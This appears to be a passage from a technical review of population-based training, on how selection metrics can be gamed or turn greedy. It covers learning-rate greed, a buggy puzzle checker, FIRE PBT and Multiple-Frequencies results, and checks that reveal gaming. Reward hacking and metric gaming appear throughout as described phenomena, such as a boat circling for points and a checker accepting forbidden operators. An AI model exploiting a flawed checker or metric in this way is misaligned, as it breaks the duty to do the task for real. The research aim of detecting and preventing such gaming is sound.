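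Settings that control the choice of training tasks can have the same effect. In the logic-puzzle experiments of Xu and colleagues, the outer loop could adjust each worker's sampling weight for each of 35 puzzle families between 0.05 and 20. At the end of the run from a poor start, the middle 80% of these weights ranged from 0.14 to 5.28.

Suppose a worker solves 90% of the puzzles in an easy family and 30% in a hard one. With equal sampling weights, it solves 60% of its training puzzles. If the weights change to 5.28 for the easy family and 0.14 for the hard one, 97% of its puzzles are easy and its solve rate rises to 88%, although it has learned nothing. Xu and colleagues ranked workers on a fixed validation set, so this shift could not affect the ranking directly.

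To find out before training whether a selection metric is gameable, an experimenter can freeze a network's weights, vary each setting that the outer loop controls, and see whether the metric changes. Any setting that changes it should be the same for all workers during evaluation.

### A yardstick that selection changes

When workers are scored against one another, every round of copying changes the opponents they face. A worker's rating can then rise because the opponents it beats have multiplied. The population can also lose the only type that beats its leader, as the rock-paper-scissors population lost paper.

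Cycles among trained soccer teams and Go programs show that ratings can misjudge real agents. The studies that found these cycles rated finished agents and did not rerun a population under a better rating to see which workers it would have kept, so the harm to training is less certain than the error in the ratings.

### A metric narrower than the skill

The Capture the Flag agents won on changing maps but lost on a fixed map to people who could study them. Selection had never tested the agents in that situation. A metric can also be too narrow because the program that computes it checks less than the task requires.

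In two of the puzzle families that Xu and colleagues used, the player must reach a target number using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The original checker also accepted other operators, so a model could have earned full marks with a forbidden operation. Other checkers rejected correct answers. The one for magic squares rejected negative numbers, which ruled out 48.8% of its own reference answers. Selecting on that score would have favoured workers that avoided correct answers containing negative numbers.

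Xu and colleagues used only independent learners to compare the original and corrected puzzles, so the study does not show how quickly copying would have spread such a trick.

### Early gains over final ability

Population-based training copies workers in the middle of a run, but the designer wants the best agent at the end. A worker's current score can measure its present skill correctly and still predict its final skill poorly.

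The learning rate is the standard example. In the walking-robot runs, workers that cut it early replaced the rest. A high rate makes each update large, so the weights keep overshooting a good solution. Lowering the rate lets them settle, which improves the score at once but makes it harder to reach a better solution elsewhere. Once every worker has a low rate, the run has no high-rate workers left for comparison.

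*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* demonstrates this on the ImageNet image dataset. The usual hand-tuned schedule keeps the learning rate high for 30 passes through the training images, then cuts it to a tenth, with further cuts after 60 and 80 passes. Workers could copy one another every 2,400 steps, or about every two passes. About 15 rounds of selection therefore took place before the hand-tuned schedule would make its first cut, and each round favoured workers with lower rates. Mutation could halve the rate, so four halvings in a row would take it below a tenth of its starting value.

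Better ways of choosing mutations do not solve the problem. Doulazmi and colleagues also tested PB2, which uses a statistical model to choose new hyperparameters, on their simulated robots. PB2 matched or beat ordinary population-based training in most tasks but still fell behind random search in the long run.

#### Ranking by rate of improvement

The 2021 method, FIRE PBT, changes the metric for part of the population. With 50 workers, it forms four groups of eight and uses the other 18 as evaluators. One group ranks its workers on current score, as usual. Each of the other groups ranks its workers by how well their networks improve under the settings of the next group along:

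1. An evaluator copies the weights of a worker in the group.
2. It takes its hyperparameters from the best worker in the next group, which will often have a lower learning rate.
3. It continues training and records its scores as a learning curve.
4. The method compares this curve with those of other evaluators. The faster the improvement, the higher the original worker's fitness.
5. If the evaluator is improving significantly faster than the worker whose hyperparameters it borrowed, that worker copies the evaluator's weights.

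A network can thus pass through all four groups in turn, with each setting one section of its learning-rate schedule. Cutting its learning rate early also gives a worker little advantage, because the evaluators test all workers' weights under similar settings.

The method compares curves from the same score onward, because comparing raw slopes would favour weak networks, which have more room to improve. Suppose network A starts at 50%, reaches 66% after 1,000 steps and 69% after 2,000. Network B starts at 66% and reaches 71% after 1,000 steps. A has the steeper average slope, but B ranks higher because it gains 5 points in the 1,000 steps after 66%, while A gains 3.

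This relies on the assumption that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will finish higher. Doulazmi and colleagues call the assumption "quite strong". A network that improves quickly and then stalls would violate it. A worker's fitness also depends partly on which other workers are being evaluated at the time, because it is the sum of the worker's leads over them.

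The ImageNet results below are average accuracies over five experiments of 50 workers each. The last column shows the result of training a new network from scratch on all the training images, using the schedule that produced the best network.

| Method | Validation, used for selection | Test, same network | Test, schedule rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random search around the hand-tuned schedule | 80.49% | 76.04% | 76.60% |
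| Ordinary population-based training | 75.78% | 70.91% | 71.69% |
| FIRE PBT | 80.59% | 76.06% | 76.51% |

Ranking by improvement recovered almost five points of test accuracy and matched the hand-tuned schedule. On two simulated robots, Ant and Humanoid, FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher final scores than random search and ordinary population-based training, though each method had only three runs.

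#### Ranking at several intervals

Doulazmi and colleagues keep the current score as the metric and change how often workers act on it. They argue that the best proxy for long-term performance is long-term performance itself. Their Multiple-Frequencies method splits 32 workers into four groups of eight, which copy every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. In a billion-step run, the fastest group has 1,000 rounds of copying and the slowest has 20.

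Within each group, the bottom two workers copy the top two. The two workers just above the bottom can take over better networks from other groups, under rules that depend on which group is slower:

- If a worker from a slower group is ahead, the faster group has probably been greedy, and its worker copies both weights and hyperparameters.
- If a worker from a faster group is ahead, the slower group's worker copies only the weights and takes its hyperparameters from the best worker in its own group. A learning rate that fell too early therefore cannot spread into the slower groups.

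The table shows rewards after a billion steps, averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

| Task | Random search | Ordinary population-based training | Multiple-Frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

The new method beat random search by 6% to 36%. At 50 million steps, ordinary population-based training still matched or beat random search on four of the five tasks, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the problem.

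Two further tests support the explanation. Performance dropped when workers always copied hyperparameters along with weights, and when the groups could not exchange workers. When all 32 workers used a single interval, the best was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. By the end of training, the mixture matched or beat each of the single intervals.

Doulazmi and colleagues did not run FIRE PBT, which has no public code and whose curve smoothing is not fully described, so their study does not show which remedy works better. Their own remedy reduces greediness but does not remove it, because even the slowest group favours workers that do well within 50 million steps. A setting that pays off only after 200 million steps can still be eliminated.

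### Equal time, equal steps or equal compute

A current score also depends on how much training a worker has had. Jaderberg and colleagues compare workers' latest scores at the same moment. Xu and colleagues compare scores at equal running time on identical hardware, which they use as a measure of compute. Petrenko and colleagues compare saved scores after equal numbers of environment steps.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose worker A collects 10 million steps of experience an hour. Worker B trains four times on each batch, so it learns more from each step but collects only 2.5 million an hour. A's job started ten hours late. Twenty hours into the experiment, the records might look like this:

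| Basis of comparison | A's score | B's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same moment (A has run for 10 hours, B for 20) | 62 | 65 |
| Same steps (50 million each) | 55 | 65 |
| Same running time (10 hours each) | 62 | 54 |

B has an advantage when the comparison is made at the same moment, because its job started earlier, and also at equal steps, because it uses more computation per step. If the outer loop can change the computation per step, selection will tend to increase it, and an inherited trait will again alter the measurement. In the puzzle experiments of Xu and colleagues, the settings allowed from 24 to 1,536 answers per training iteration, a 64-fold range.

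The right basis depends on what is scarce. Equal steps suit a physical robot, which collects experience slowly, while equal running time suits a language model, where the main expense is GPU time. The three methods agree when all jobs start together, run without interruption and use the same computation per step.

Xu and colleagues give each worker a clock that runs during training and evaluation and stops while its job is suspended. A worker compares its score with the latest score each peer had recorded by the same clock time. It ignores peers that have stalled, and it keeps its own clock when it copies a peer's weights.

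Comparing workers after equal running time is fairer but still favours early gains. In these experiments, a worker had to wait at least 40 minutes between changes of settings, about 1% of a 66-hour run. The slowest group in the Multiple-Frequencies experiments waited for 5% of the run.

### Why strong selection makes a flawed metric worse

A weak search may never find a fault in the metric. Suppose one altered worker in 1,000 finds a trick that puts it at the top of the ranking without improving its skill. One round with 40 altered workers has about a 4% chance of producing such a worker, while 100 rounds, with 4,000 altered workers, have about a 98% chance. Once a worker finds the trick, copying spreads it to others.

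Selection pressure is how strongly a higher score raises a worker's chance of being copied. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* sets it with a parameter α, choosing workers for copying in proportion to e^(αF), where F is the fitness score. With α = 100, a worker that scores 0.01 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be copied.

The theory assumes a very large population in which the inner loop is fast enough for the weights θ to settle into a stable distribution between rounds of copying. Each hyperparameter setting h then has an effective fitness, an average over the weights that training with h produces:

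F̄(h) = log E[ e^(F(θ, h)) ]

Borghi, Im and Pareschi prove that the population's average setting moves exponentially fast towards the one that maximises this effective fitness, provided that this best setting is unique, the initial population already covers it, and selection pressure is strong enough. They present the result as a guarantee that the method finds the fittest hyperparameters, but if the metric is a flawed proxy, the population moves just as reliably towards the proxy's maximum.

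Suppose a setting h gives a true skill of −h², which is highest at h = 0, and a metric of −(h − 1)², which is highest at h = 1. The population's average setting starts at −2 and, under very strong selection, follows 1 − 3e^(−t), where t is the expected number of times each worker has been replaced.

| Replacements per worker, t | Average setting | Metric | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2 | −9 | −4 |
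| 1.1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | −0.16 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.95 | −0.003 | −0.89 |

The metric and the skill rise together until t = 1.1, so a researcher who compared them before then would have approved the metric. After that, the metric keeps rising while the skill falls. The same happens with language models when they are optimised on a proxy for too long.

Strong selection can also favour erratic training. If the scores that a setting produces follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, its effective fitness, put back on the scale of the scores, is m + αv/2. Consider a steady setting with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and an erratic one with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.05:

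| Selection pressure | Steady setting | Erratic setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α = 10 | 0.702 | 0.693 |
| α = 50 | 0.710 | 0.743 |

Under stronger selection pressure, the setting with the lower average wins because it sometimes produces very good networks. Those networks do score well when others copy them, but in this model the next stretch of training erases their advantage.

Averaging several scores before selection reduces the effect. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* tested this with 500 networks that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Ranking the networks by their average score over a larger number of recent episodes gave steadier scores and faster progress.

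The theory assumes that weights settle between rounds, which is a serious limitation because networks in long training runs are usually still improving when the next round begins. Greediness comes from this unfinished improvement, so the analysis cannot measure it.

### Gaming in the inner loop and in the outer loop

The inner loop can game the training reward by learning behaviour that earns reward without the intended skill, and the outer loop can game the selection metric by copying workers whose high scores don't reflect that skill. Whether the outer loop corrects a fault or spreads it depends on whether the fault is in the reward or the metric.

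| Location of the fault | Example | Effect of the outer loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training reward only | A boat earns points for hitting targets, but workers are ranked on finishing the race | Replaces the workers that circle for points, if others finish |
| Selection metric only | A worker's own settings change how the experiment measures it | Spreads the settings that flatter the score |
| Both | One faulty checker marks training and validation answers | Copies a trick that the inner loop has learned |

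A simulation in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* shows an outer loop correcting the first kind of fault. The true score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), as in the 2017 toy problem, but each worker's training loss pulls both weights, a and b, towards its own target, d. Ignoring noise, every worker has the maximum training score of 1.2 once training has settled, whatever its target. Its true score is 1.2 − 2d², so a worker with d = 0.5 scores 0.7. Selection on the true score can therefore correct an error that doesn't show in the training score.

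In the simulation, 100 workers copied one another every 50 training steps. The median true score jumped at each round of copying, then slipped until the next because the inner loop kept pulling the weights towards the wrong targets and mutation kept producing new wrong targets. Over many rounds, the targets gathered around 0. Selection on outcomes can therefore remove inner-loop gaming from a population, although the gaming returns between rounds.

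Selection also requires workers that differ on the metric. If every worker in the boat race circles for points, ranking them by whether they finish cannot separate them. The outer loop can't select for finishing until some worker finishes, by luck or after a change in its reward weights.

Clear cases of outer-loop gaming in population-based runs are scarce. The nearest comes from the experiments of Xu and colleagues, where part of the population's lead disappeared once all agents were evaluated at the same temperature. The robots that got stuck running on one leg are harder to classify. Their reward measured running correctly, so this counts as gaming only if the designer wanted a two-legged gait. The lack of clear cases is weak evidence that gaming is rare, because detecting it requires a second measure of the skill, and many studies report only the selection metric or a closely related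 one.

### Checks that reveal gaming

#### A second metric

The easiest check is to track a measure that plays no part in selection. If the gain is real, that measure should rise along with the selection metric. The first two rows below compare a population with a baseline from the 2017 work of Jaderberg and colleagues. The other two compare a larger population, which undergoes more selection, with a smaller one.

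| Comparison | Selection metric | Second measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image generation, against the best baseline | 6.39 → 6.80 | 6.45 → 6.89 |
| English–German translation, against a tuned baseline | 23.71 → 24.23 | 22.30 → 22.65 |
| Logic puzzles, 8 → 16 workers | 80.35% → 82.10% | 79.36% → 80.96% |
| ImageNet with FIRE PBT, 22 → 50 workers | 80.07% → 80.59% | 76.17% → 76.06% |

Nearly all of the gain carried over in image generation and logic puzzles, and about two-thirds in translation. On ImageNet, the larger population scored higher on validation but slightly lower on the test. That drop is well within the variation between runs, so it shows only that the validation gain did not clearly transfer.

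These second measures closely resemble the first. The image scores apply one formula to two classifiers, both translation scores are BLEU, and the puzzle scores use the same checking programs on different puzzles. They can detect a population that has fitted one test set, but a fault in the scoring method would raise the scores in both columns. Human ratings of the translations would be a stronger check.

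#### New opponents and partners

For skills that involve other players, the experimenter can freeze some high-ranked and some low-ranked workers and test them with players from outside the population. If the ranking reflects skill that carries over to new players, the high-ranked workers should still do better. The cooking studies tested finished agents in this way. Repeating the test during training would also show when the metric starts to diverge from the skill.

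#### An opponent trained to exploit the winner

The experimenter can also train a new agent solely to beat the top-ranked worker, as in the Street Fighter study. Enough training may produce an agent that beats almost any fixed opponent, so a high success rate alone is weak evidence about the metric. Training another new agent against a low-ranked worker gives a useful comparison. If the top-ranked worker takes no more training to beat, the metric has not selected for resistance to exploitation.

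#### Reruns that change only the metric

Other checks can show that a metric has gone wrong, but only rerunning training with a different metric shows whether that metric produces a better agent. The rerun should keep the same number of workers, starting weights, copying and mutation rules, and compute. The final comparison should use a measure that neither population was selected on.

The ImageNet comparison between FIRE PBT and ordinary population-based training comes close to isolating the effect of the selection metric, but FIRE PBT also split the population and set workers aside as evaluators. The single-interval runs of Doulazmi and colleagues are better controlled, but they changed only the interval between copying rounds, so they don't test the metric.

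The compute required probably helps explain why such reruns are rare. At 2,112 GPU-hours per population, comparing two metrics on the logic puzzles with five random seeds each would take 21,120 GPU-hours. The longest simulated-robot runs by Doulazmi and colleagues took about 60 GPU-hours each, so the same comparison there would take only about 600.
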